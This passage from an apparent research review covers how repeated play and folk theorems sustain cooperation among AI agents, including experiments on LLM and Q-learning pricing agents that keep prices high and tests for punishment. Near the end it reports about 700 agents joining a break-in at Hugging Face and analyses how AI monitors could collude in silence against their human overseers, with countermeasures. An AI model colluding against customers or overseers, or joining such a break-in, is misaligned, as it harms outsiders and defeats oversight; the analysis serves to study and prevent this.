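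As evidence accumulates, the draws increasingly lead to the same plan, and the agents' forecasts of each other become accurate along the path that play takes. The agents' near-best replies to these forecasts then form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

The theorem assumes that everyone sees all past actions and that the opponent's true strategy is on the agent's list. It also assumes that play eventually rules out the listed strategies that would call for a different reply. The theorem doesn't cover some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, but it does cover both games used as running examples.

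The most demanding assumption is that each agent's list of possible strategies includes the opponent's true strategy. The opponent is learning too, so its true strategy includes how it updates its beliefs and draws from its own list. Kang points out that even a learner follows one fixed rule for turning histories into actions, and that the other agent has to learn this rule. But each agent's list must then contain the other's entire learning procedure, and a short list of familiar strategies is unlikely to include it. Agents from different developers would be even less likely to have the right lists.

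The agents may also converge to permanent mutual defection. Kang proves that agents that only predict the opponent's next move and reply to it converge to an equilibrium of the stage game, which in this case is mutual defection. Even when the outcome is cooperative, the threats behind it may not be credible, because forecasts have to be accurate only along the actual path of play.

Kang tested three ways of choosing actions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its victim −5. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with a 75% chance after every round. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium, averaged over 20 games:

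| How the agent chose | Any equilibrium | The described cooperative path | The same path, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, with reasoning off | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Predicted the next move, then replied | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Inferred a strategy, then planned ahead | 100% | 99.5% | 73% |

The first column of results counts mutual defection as a success, so it doesn't measure cooperation. For the other two columns, the prompt included a cooperative plan and an instruction to expect the opponent to follow it. Agents that considered only the next move still defected, since defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff for a single move. The planning agents almost always cooperated, and they still cooperated most of the time when they had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations.

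In the planning agents, the model only had to pick the opponent's strategy from a list, and a separate procedure then simulated possible replies and chose the best one. The results show that a model with this support can carry out a cooperative plan that somebody gives it, but not that it would choose such a plan itself.

The plan also included a finite punishment. After a defection, the victim defects for three rounds while the offender keeps cooperating, much like the day of amends in the two-action game. As described, the punishment does not restart if the offender refuses to cooperate. The plan is therefore not subgame perfect, because an offender that also defects gets 0 instead of −5 in each of those rounds, and the victim still returns to cooperation afterwards. The plan can still deter defection, since even an offender that refuses gains 2 once and then loses 3 in each of the next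 three rounds. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the planning agents would carry out a punishment. When they knew the payoffs, they almost never left the cooperative path in the scored rounds. They left it more often when they had to learn the payoffs, but the score measures only how often play matched the path, not how agents responded to a defection.

*CoopEval* suggests that agents can cooperate without this kind of planning. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash was given no plan and scored as well without reasoning as with it. However, that game was safer for cooperators, who got 0 instead of −5 when cheated. Differences between models or prompts may matter too.

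### How far the wording moves the results

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured the effect of wording. They had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and described each agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. They wrote this description in three formats with the same meaning (plain prose, a bulleted list and a table) and ran each version 30 times.

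In an audit of GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by one point.

In *CoopEval*, which also tested GPT-5.2, repetition raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 10% to 77%. Every agent received the same standard prompt format, which makes comparisons between the benchmark's mechanisms fairer than comparisons with other studies. A different format could still change the gaps between mechanisms, especially if it affects one mechanism more than another.

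The experiments that vary δ also use differently worded prompts. Zheng and colleagues addressed the models as undergraduates recruited for a research project, while the prompts in *CoopEval* described an abstract game with another player. When two experiments give different results on whether δ matters, the cause could be the models, the payoffs or the prompts.

Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure robustness separately for each claim and each model. The most recent models in these experiments include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5-27B, and developers have since released stronger ones. Models of the same generation already differ so much that none of these cooperation rates is a safe basis for predicting a successor's.

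A firm that wants to know whether its agent will cooperate would therefore have to test it with its actual prompt. Even then, the result would depend on the partner's prompt, which the firm normally cannot see and the partner can change at any time.

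## Do pricing agents punish? Tests of learned enforcement

Two agents may cooperate because each expects punishment if it defects, or because neither has ever tried defecting. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the cooperation rate alone, but they can by forcing one agent to defect and recording how the other responds. They have done this most thoroughly with software that sets prices.

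Competing sellers who keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Each could earn more for a round by undercutting the other, so they face a repeated dilemma much like the two-action game. Economists generally call high prices collusion only if a threat of punishment supports them.

### A short price war after a forced cut

The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply, and they choose prices simultaneously in every round. More customers choose the cheaper seller as the price gap widens, and some buy nothing.

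In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. At the monopoly price of about 1.93, each would earn 0.337. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price by the most profitable amount earns 0.412 for one round, while its rival earns 0.200. By the usual formula, permanent Nash reversion can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least about 0.4. The main experiment used a δ of 0.95.

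The agents learned by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given the two prices charged in the previous round. Because there are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each round, the agent updated the entry for the price it had just tried:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

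The learning rate α was 0.15. The agents initially chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. Each run lasted at least several hundred thousand rounds and ended once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

By then, the agents were earning about 85% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. Agents with no memory of the previous round, which cannot punish, set prices close to the competitive level. The agents' share of that extra profit also shrank as δ fell, to 16% at δ = 0.35, although the decline began well above the threshold of δ = 0.4. These results are roughly what the folk theorem predicts.

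Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, to the level that maximised its profit in that round. Afterwards both agents followed their learned strategies again. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price in response by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The agent that had cut first also kept its price low. Both then raised their prices gradually, and the price war usually ended after five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

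This looks like a finite punishment in which both agents take part, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's Theorem 1. Prices stayed above the competitive level, so the punishment was milder than the theory allows. Grim trigger never appeared, since agents that experiment would eventually set it off by accident.

### Deviations that last longer than one round

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents, then switched off learning and tested the finished strategies. The price war recurred in almost every pair, and the one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, the agent that cut its price gained 0.035 in that round and lost 0.208 afterwards.

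However, a forced price rise provoked the same response. When one agent raised its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and then returned to its usual price. Human cartels are not known to punish a member for charging more. But this result alone does not rule out punishment, because a strategy can treat all deviations alike, as Abreu's penal codes do.

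The return to high prices is also weak evidence of a punishment scheme. In each of 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same price or cycle of prices, so these pairs would have recovered from any disturbance. Even agents with random tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though more slowly. But a genuine punishment scheme can also recover from any starting point. In the three-action game, one day of mutual penalising leads back to cooperation whatever happened the day before.

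Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore calculated each agent's best possible strategy against its partner. With learning switched off, the partner always responds to the same pair of previous prices in the same way, so dynamic programming can find the price that is most profitable over the long run for each of the 225 possible pairs. Switching to this strategy raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents, or 6%, were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

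In a flawed version of the day of amends in the two-action game, the partner defects for a day after an offence, then resumes cooperation even if the offender refused to make amends. At δ = 0.9, an agent that defects once and makes amends averages 1.92, compared with 2 for steady cooperation. An agent that defects every day alternates between 3 and 1 and averages 2.05. A test that forces one defection and then lets the agent follow its usual strategy would miss the gain from defecting every day.

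By the one-shot deviation principle, testers would have to check single deviations after *every* history, including those in the middle of a price war. The forced cut tests deviations only from the agents' usual prices.

Calvano and colleagues checked for best responses and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found a Nash equilibrium along the path of play in about half of their runs, though very rarely a subgame-perfect one. The average loss from failing to play a best response was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation covered only a single change of price followed by a return to the agent's own strategy, which would explain most of the difference.

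They also changed the original training procedure, training most pairs for a fixed two million rounds instead of waiting for the strategies to stabilise. When they trained five pairs by the original rule, the one-round cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best deviation still gained 10.4% on average. The sample is small, but the result suggests that longer training narrows the gap without closing it.

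The agents missed these profitable plans because they stopped experimenting. As random choices became rarer, play concentrated on a few pairs of prices, so most entries in the tables were based on little experience. The tables were large enough, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could write a version of grim trigger into one of the same size.

They also re-paired agents from separate training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar fall in profits when they re-paired agents that could still learn. Those agents partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

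Changing partners could also disrupt agents that do punish, since two grim-trigger agents with different target prices would treat each other as cheats. But coordination collapsed just as much when the re-paired agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The agents' responses had evidently become specific to the pair.

The agents also failed to cooperate with a partner that did punish. Within four rounds, 77% of them undercut a grim-trigger seller that had started by cooperating, and they never restored cooperation. They had not met such a partner in training and could no longer learn, so the result shows only that their existing strategies did not transfer.

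### Two verdicts on the same kind of agent

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) classifies Q-learning agents as punishers in the same pricing game. The test copies a running market, including the random draws still to come, and forces one agent in the copy to change its price for a round. Any difference between the copy and the original then comes from the forced change, apart from some noise in how language models run. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is made to cut its price to 1.63 in the copy. If the other seller charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, and its response is scored as 1.

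Even a seller that cares only about its current profit lowers its price when a rival does. In this market, it matches between 29% and 44% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it exceeds this baseline and the deviation is unprofitable. The Q-learning agents lowered their prices by 1.3 times the rival's cut, and the deviator lost money.

The two studies agree about what follows a one-round price cut, but they set different standards for deterrence. The agents enforce high prices by Tran and Yu's standard, because a seller loses if it cuts once and then resumes its usual strategy, but not by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's, because a seller that could plan against its rival's fixed strategy would profit. The folk theorem requires the stricter standard, since no deviation is profitable in its equilibria. Only one of the 1,024 pairs met that standard.

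The weaker standard may still be useful for predicting prices. To gain the 17.5%, a seller would have to know its rival's whole strategy or discover it through costly experiments, and the rival would have to keep that strategy unchanged. Two simple agents that have stopped experimenting could therefore keep prices high for a long time without being in equilibrium. The arrangement is more likely to break down if one firm switches to an agent that can find the more profitable strategy.

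### Agents that learn faster

Q-learning needs so many rounds that its relevance to real markets is doubtful. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network estimates the value of prices and another chooses among them. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, so the agents need much less experience than Q-learning agents. The simulations lasted 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years if prices change hourly.

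Across 100 runs, the agents earned about 30% of the extra profit from monopoly pricing. In 36% of the cases tested, counting the two agents in each run separately, a one-round price cut did not pay. In these cases, the rival punished the cut for one round, and prices then rose gradually to their earlier level.

That share alone does not measure punishment. It was higher after only 10,000 rounds, at 41%, although prices were still close to the competitive level. At the competitive price, a price cut is unprofitable even if nobody responds, so agents can pass the test without punishing. The profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so even when agents failed the test, there was not necessarily much to exploit.

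Frick also repeated the price cut for five rounds, and 83% of the cuts that had been unprofitable for one round were still unprofitable. This is a tougher test, but it still doesn't show what the best plan against each rival would be. Among the Q-learning agents, a one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, although only 6% of agents were playing a best response. The 36% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of Frick's agents that were playing a best response.

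In one run that Frick examined closely, prices recovered after a small cut but settled near the competitive level after a large one. The punishment in that run depended on the size of the cut, although Abreu showed that in theory it need not.

### What language models learn from their rivals

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, in the pricing game. They varied the rival it faced in training, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. In one test, they forced one copy to cut its price by 10% and measured the other's response. In another, they forced it to charge the price that would earn it the most in that round, and checked whether this still paid once they counted later rounds. The table shows results for the first training run of each kind:

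| Rival in training | Profit with a copy (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Share of a 10% cut that the copy matched | Did the best one-round price pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.10 | 0% | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit for tat | 0.96 | 0% | Yes |
| A seller that often cheats | 0.96 | 100% | No |

The model learned to add a fixed amount to its cost and ignore its rival's price when it trained against copies of itself. When it trained instead against a seller that always copied its last price, it learned that cutting was a mistake and kept its price high. That seller never cut first, so the model never needed to respond to a cut. Two copies of this second agent keep prices high because each learned to avoid cuts that would be punished, even though neither would punish the other for cutting.

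The cheating seller undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half the rounds. The model learned to match these cuts, which amounts to playing tit for tat. Two copies of this agent charged about twice their cost, the same price and profit as the copies trained against tit for tat. Only the forced cut showed that the pair trained against the cheating seller would respond to cheating and the other pair would not.

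Training against the cheat did not reliably produce enforcement. Copies both kept prices high and made a 10% price cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. Even where copies matched cuts in full, cuts of up to 5% were profitable because the pair had settled on a price above the monopoly price.

The cheat stopped cheating for ten rounds if the model responded more harshly, by starting a price war with a price well below both the competitive level and the cheat's own price. Like Penalise in the three-action game, this punishment was costly to the punisher, but early in a training episode it would still have earned the model more than matching the cuts. The model tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely to learn its value.

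When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the language model's responses with a price war during training, the model learned to start price wars in all four runs. In three of those runs, however, the trained copies started them only in situations similar to those where the researchers had forced them. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned the price war without being forced in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience. The language model, like the Q-learners that missed their best deviations, learned only about actions it had tried often enough.

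### Models that write about price wars

A firm can also ask a general-purpose language model to set prices without further training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and kept notes for themselves but could not communicate. The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both prompts included an instruction to maximise long-run profit. One also included a warning against actions that reduce profitability, and the other included a statement that a lower price usually brings more sales.

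Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and profits under the first were close to the monopoly level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were again higher under the first prompt, but prices under the second averaged slightly below the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the agents' notes and prices. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war, and asked it for a new price. On average, the price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Advice to undercut the rival lowered the price by a similar amount, so erasing the old notes alone cannot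 explain both effects.

These results show that concern about a price war can keep an agent's own price up, but not that its rival would start one. To test that, Fish and colleagues used the prices the agents actually charged. When a rival's previous price had been 1 lower, an agent's price was about 0.10 lower under the first prompt and 0.02 lower under the second.

A link of this kind can arise without punishment, because a seller that maximises only its current profit also follows its rival's price. Tran and Yu found a stronger link, 0.21, for a gpt-oss-20b agent that had no reason to punish because its prompt made only the current round count.

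Their forced price cuts provide more direct evidence. Of nine pricing agents that worked from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller concerned only with current profit would have matched about 37% of it. The estimates were too noisy to show whether the cut was profitable, so the conclusion that GPT-5.2 punished depends on the size of its response. GPT-5.2 also reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues report that their findings of high prices also hold for GPT-5.2, but their runs were longer.

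An agent's writing was a poor predictor of its behaviour. The open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but did not retaliate. GPT-5.2, which did retaliate, mentioned them in 46%.

### How to test for enforcement

Together, these studies suggest a test with four steps:

1. Force one agent to deviate, using cuts of several sizes. A pair of agents may deter a cut of 20% and not one of 5%.
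2. Compare the result with an undisturbed copy of the same market, and with the response of a seller that cares only about its current profit.
3. Find the best deviation against the other agent's fixed strategy, allowing it to last for any number of rounds.
4. Change the partner, for example to an agent from another training run or to one that is known to punish.

Testers should first try the procedure on agents they have instructed to punish, to check that it can detect punishment. Tran and Yu did this with Qwen3-8B, whose response to a price cut was 1.72 times the size of the cut.

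The second step is harder for a model that runs on its provider's servers, because the same prompt may not produce the same answer twice. When Tran and Yu compared two copies of a market without any deviation, the copies agreed in 94–98% of calls when they ran the model themselves, but in only 23–45% through OpenAI's interface. Testers can average out this noise by repeating the test more times.

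For a Q-learning agent with 225 possible situations, a computer can find the best deviation exactly. A language model may respond to a long price history and its own notes, which create too many situations to check. Testers could instead hold the agent's strategy fixed and train a challenger to earn as much as possible against it. If the challenger earns more than the agent's usual partner did, the high prices are not an equilibrium. Failing to earn more doesn't prove that they are, because a better challenger might still do so.

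The same calculation can test whether the punishment is credible. Testers would start just after a price cut and look for the best strategy for the agent that is supposed to punish. If that agent could earn more by ignoring the cut, its punishment is not credible, and its owner might want to remove that response.

Tests that vary the partner should also vary how a firm uses the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves if they chose a price every round from a full record that included the rival's prices. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and periodically issued probabilities for different prices moved towards the competitive level. Testing a model in one of these roles is therefore of little use for predicting its behaviour in the other.

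A firm can run the whole test only if it has copies of both agents, and it will rarely have its competitor's. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a simulation of the market. For a language-model agent, the authorities would also need its prompt, its notes and the exact version of the model.

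## Which outcomes repetition sustains, and whether they are safe

The folk theorem covers outcomes that harm people outside the game, as high prices harm customers, and others that harm the players themselves.

### A rule that keeps everyone miserable

*Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* discusses a thought experiment about 100 prisoners in a hot room. In every round, each prisoner sets a dial to a whole number from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of all the dials. Everyone wants the room to be as cool as possible. Lowering a dial always cools the room, so 30 is strictly dominant, and in a single round everyone would choose it.

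Suppose the prisoners play repeatedly, and each sets their dial to a required number every round. The required number is 99 in the first round. If anyone sets a dial below the required number, it is 100 in the next round. Otherwise it is 99.

A prisoner who turns the dial from 99 to 30 cools the room by 69/100, or 0.69 degrees, but makes the next round 1 degree hotter. During the punishment, turning the dial from 100 to 30 cools the room by 0.70 degrees but extends the punishment by a round, which makes that round 1 degree hotter than it would have been. Neither deviation benefits the prisoner if the discount factor δ is at least 0.70. The rule is then subgame perfect by the one-shot deviation principle, even though every prisoner would prefer a room at 30 degrees.

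In the version in *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, punishment lasts forever. This is a Nash equilibrium for patient prisoners, but it is not subgame perfect, because once every dial is at 100 for good, any prisoner can cool the room without further consequences. One commenter argues that punishing the non-punishers could not fix this, since a prisoner who always chooses 30 keeps the temperature at or below 99.3. A one-round punishment stays within that limit when δ is at least 0.70, because the discounted average temperature from the start of the punishment is 100 − δ.

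All the prisoners have the same payoff, as in the three-player matching game where the folk theorem fails. They can still punish, because setting a dial to 100 hurts everybody. A larger group makes the trap easier to sustain, since each dial has less effect. With 1,000 prisoners, the same rule would work at any δ of at least 0.07.

The two service agents could get stuck in a similar way in the three-action game. Suppose a public signal tells them to cooperate on half of all days and penalise each other on the rest. Each averages 0, although each would get 1 a day if both defected every day. An agent that defects instead of following the signal gains 1 that day. One day of mutual penalising then lowers its payoff by 2 compared with its average, so the threat keeps both agents following the signal if δ is at least 1/2.

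This cannot happen in the two-action game, because each agent can guarantee itself 1. Penalising helps less patient agents to cooperate, but every outcome it adds for very patient agents gives at least one of them less than mutual defection would.

### What could select a better equilibrium

Several commenters on the thought experiment object that such an equilibrium is contrived. A prisoner could learn the rule from experience only if nearly everyone already followed it, and a group that discussed its rules beforehand would be unlikely to choose this one. One commenter suggests that the rule might be a relic. If the room was once freezing, the prisoners had good reason to punish anyone who turned the heat down, and they may have kept doing so after the room warmed up. AI agents could inherit a rule in the same way if their owners kept old prompts or code after conditions changed.

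The equilibrium is also fragile, because it deters only prisoners who deviate alone. Suppose two of them keep their dials at 30. The other 98 respond with 100 in every round, but the temperature is then 98.6 degrees, still cooler than 99. Neither of the two gains by raising their dial, since the other would still trigger the punishment. The remaining 98 face the same situation, so each would do better to choose 30 too.

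A commenter also simulated the game with agents that could always choose 30, always choose 100, choose at random or follow the rule. At each step, an agent kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked again, favouring strategies with better rewards. In all ten runs, every agent settled on 30 within 10,000 steps. The agents started with random strategies, so the simulation does not show how long a group would take to escape if everyone began by following the rule.

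Shared training might help agents leave a bad equilibrium together, because copies of one model can expect each other to reason alike. That expectation can be wrong. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, describes experiments in which language-model agents received a score for their supposed similarity to their partners. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or a random control. The agents also tended to overestimate their similarity to other models.

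Groups of agents can settle on conventions that tests of single agents would miss. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), interacting agents can form collective biases that researchers cannot trace to any individual, so aligning each agent separately does not guarantee an aligned population.

A focal point, meaning a choice that stands out to everyone, could also determine which outcome the players reach. In the prison, 30 is both the lowest setting and the best for everybody. Two firms dividing up work at different costs may have no obvious choice, and for two sellers the obvious choice may be the monopoly price.

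Communication has the same double effect. Prisoners who can talk would quickly agree to abandon the rule, because both the target path and the punishment are worse for all of them than 30 degrees, but sellers may agree on a higher price. Evolution also favours whatever benefits the agents. In *CoopEval*, for example, the simulated selection of better-scoring models counted only the players' payoffs.

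### Harm to people who cannot punish

Players can secure at least their minmax values by changing their own strategies. The folk theorem sets no limit on losses to people outside the game, because they have no strategy to change.

Suppose the two service agents could both save effort by skipping a privacy check on the sales records. The risk falls on the people named in the records. If neither firm loses anything, neither agent has a reason to punish the other for it. An agent that insisted on the check would deliver more slowly, and its partner might treat the delay as a defection.

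Price collusion works the same way, since the condition on δ does not include the customers' losses. A customer who refuses to buy gives up a useful product and barely affects the sellers, so each customer would rather leave the boycott to others. An agent that buys for thousands of customers could itself be a player in the game and take its business elsewhere for several rounds after a price rise, provided that it had another supplier and could tell collusion from an increase in costs.

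Researchers therefore need a way to tell harmful cooperation from useful cooperation. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes collusion as cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) also defines it by harm to other agents or outside parties, and leaves the platform's operator to decide what counts as harm. This definition works even when nobody knows what the agents want, but how well it protects outsiders depends on the operator. Tewolde similarly recommends evaluating who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it.

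AI agents cooperated to do harm in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part, mainly because they wanted to know how an evaluation would score them. The agents were generally inclined to help each other. The investigators did not notice free-riding, and they found very few explicit trades of favours. Some agents pressed others to honour commitments, but the report does not show that punishment sustained the coordination. Agents may therefore cooperate against outsiders without the threats that the folk theorem relies on.

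The theorem applies to AI systems that are supposed to check each other. Many safety methods rely on agents that challenge or evaluate one another, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the cooperative outcome is collusion against the humans in charge.

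With the payoffs of the two-action game, agents that meet repeatedly can sustain silence through Nash reversion if δ is at least 1/2. A designer who wants honest reports has to weaken the conditions that sustain silence. Changing the pairs often makes an agent less likely to meet a partner it has reported again, and keeping reports anonymous makes it harder for that partner to retaliate.

Rewarding reports also makes silence harder to sustain. If a reward raises a lone reporter's payoff from 3 to 4, Nash reversion sustains silence only if δ is at least 2/3. With a larger reward, patient agents could earn more by taking turns to report each other than by staying silent.

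Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose adapting such measures from human institutions, including audits, sanctions and leniency for whistleblowers. They list the boundary between beneficial cooperation and harmful collusion as an open problem. This boundary matters here because changing partners often would also make it harder for the two service agents to trust each other.

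### What punishment without an enforcer takes for granted

In the folk theorem's constructions, the players carry out every punishment themselves. They still depend on things that they have to share:

- Identities that last long enough for a punishment to reach whoever earned it.
- Records of past actions that the punishers can see and trust.
- An agreed target path, including the length of any punishment and what follows it.
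- A common definition of a deviation.

Some constructions also need a public random signal or a way to start and stop punishing together.

Even the first of these is difficult when the players are software agents. Idowu and colleagues use the term "identity fluidity" for how easily somebody can copy or modify an agent. If a firm runs 50 copies of its agent and one of them cheats, its partners need a rule about whether to punish that copy, all 50 or the firm. Idowu and colleagues also point out that when coordinated behaviour emerges from a whole group, it is difficult to attribute it to particular agents.

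The last item on the list can cause trouble even between two honest agents with perfect records. Suppose a forecast arrives five minutes after midnight, and both agents' logs show this. The receiving agent counts it as a missed delivery and defects for two days, while the sender considers it on time and sees an unprovoked defection.

Tewolde suggests that this kind of disagreement may explain why reputation did so much worse than repetition in *CoopEval*. The agents could see each other's histories but had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting them. In their written reasoning, they also expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions far more often than under any other mechanism.

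Somebody has to provide these shared institutions, and whoever keeps the records or decides what counts as late has some of a court's power. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each cooperation mechanism, based on the summaries AI companies release with their models. The card would list the infrastructure the mechanism requires, its theoretical guarantees, and its performance and safety failures in tests.

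Identities and records can support bad cooperation as well as good. A public log of every seller's prices helps buyers avoid a seller that cheats, but it also helps a cartel spot a member that offers discounts. To permit one and stop the other, an institution also has to enforce rules about the outcome.

### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested such an institution on pairs of firms run by language models. In every round, each firm chose how much to produce of two goods, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. The firms could avoid competing by each specializing in a different good, as language models had done in an earlier experiment by other researchers. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some pairs used the same model and others used two different models, with 90 runs under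 each of three conditions.

Under the first condition, there were no rules against collusion. Under the second, the prompt contained a written ban that nobody enforced. Under the third, a program compared the firms' output and market shares with fixed thresholds, and a second program applied the penalties:

1. A firm that crossed the thresholds first received a public warning, which cost it nothing.
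2. If the pattern continued, it paid a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200.
3. As a last resort, the program suspended the firm from the market for a fixed period.
4. A firm that stopped dividing the market could return to good standing, and it could earn credits that reduced its fines.

The firms' prompts included their current status and advice on how to recover it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far the firms' specialisation and each market's concentration exceeded their levels in the one-shot equilibrium.

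| Condition | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban only | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect on average, and its effect varied by model. The average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the grade in all six combinations of models.

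Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the logic with a simple condition. Let Δπ be the extra profit per round from colluding, p the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, and S the expected loss from that sanction. Colluding does not pay if

pS ≥ Δπ.

In the two-action game, colluding gives each agent 2 a day instead of 1. If the chance of a sanction is 10% a day, the sanction has to be at least 10 to offset that gain. A fine of 35% of the day's profit would be too small even if it were guaranteed, because it would take only 0.7, while a guaranteed fine of 75% would take 1.5, which is more than the gain. Neither agent has to punish the other, so sanctions can deter collusion even when both agents would otherwise want to collude.

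The institution acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Repeated sanctions, and not just the threat of them, therefore produced at least part of the improvement in the firms' behavior.

The grades probably overstate the success. They are based on specialisation and concentration, which the detection program also monitors, so a firm that learns to stay below the thresholds automatically gets a better grade. Two firms could also raise prices without affecting their grades by cutting their output of both goods equally, since this involves no specialisation. The detection program might catch this, because it also checks for quantities that move together or stay unusually similar. Lower profits are consistent with harder competition, but the fines also reduced profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may game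 fixed thresholds and that the study tested only two-firm markets.

An institution like this is a central enforcer, and its effects depend on who writes its rules. In the prison, a fine for choosing less than 99 could keep the room hot even if the prisoners stopped punishing each other.

### Programs that read each other

Agents can also sustain cooperation without repetition or fines if each can read the other's source code before acting. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows that such program games can support exactly the payoffs that players can produce by choosing their actions independently, as long as no player gets less than its minmax value. This does not require patience, so two sellers whose pricing programs can read each other could hold the monopoly price in a single sale, and changing their partners would not stop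 them.

Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that compare text, like the one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. An extra space in one copy makes both programs defect, as the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld explained in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP. He also recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thought the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

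A more robust approach is to simulate the other program. Oesterheld's version for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends when one of them cooperates immediately, as eventually happens.

In the two-action game, a program that always defects against this one gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. Cooperating gives it 2, so defecting is no better than cooperating if ε is at most 1/2. This is the condition for grim trigger with 1 − ε in place of δ. The programs are in effect playing a repeated game in simulation, where 1 − ε is the chance of another round.

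With three players, if each program simulates both opponents, new simulations start faster than old ones finish, so the programs may never stop. A program that simulates only one opponent, chosen at random, may lack the information to decide whom to punish, because an opponent that defects may have been punishing the third player.

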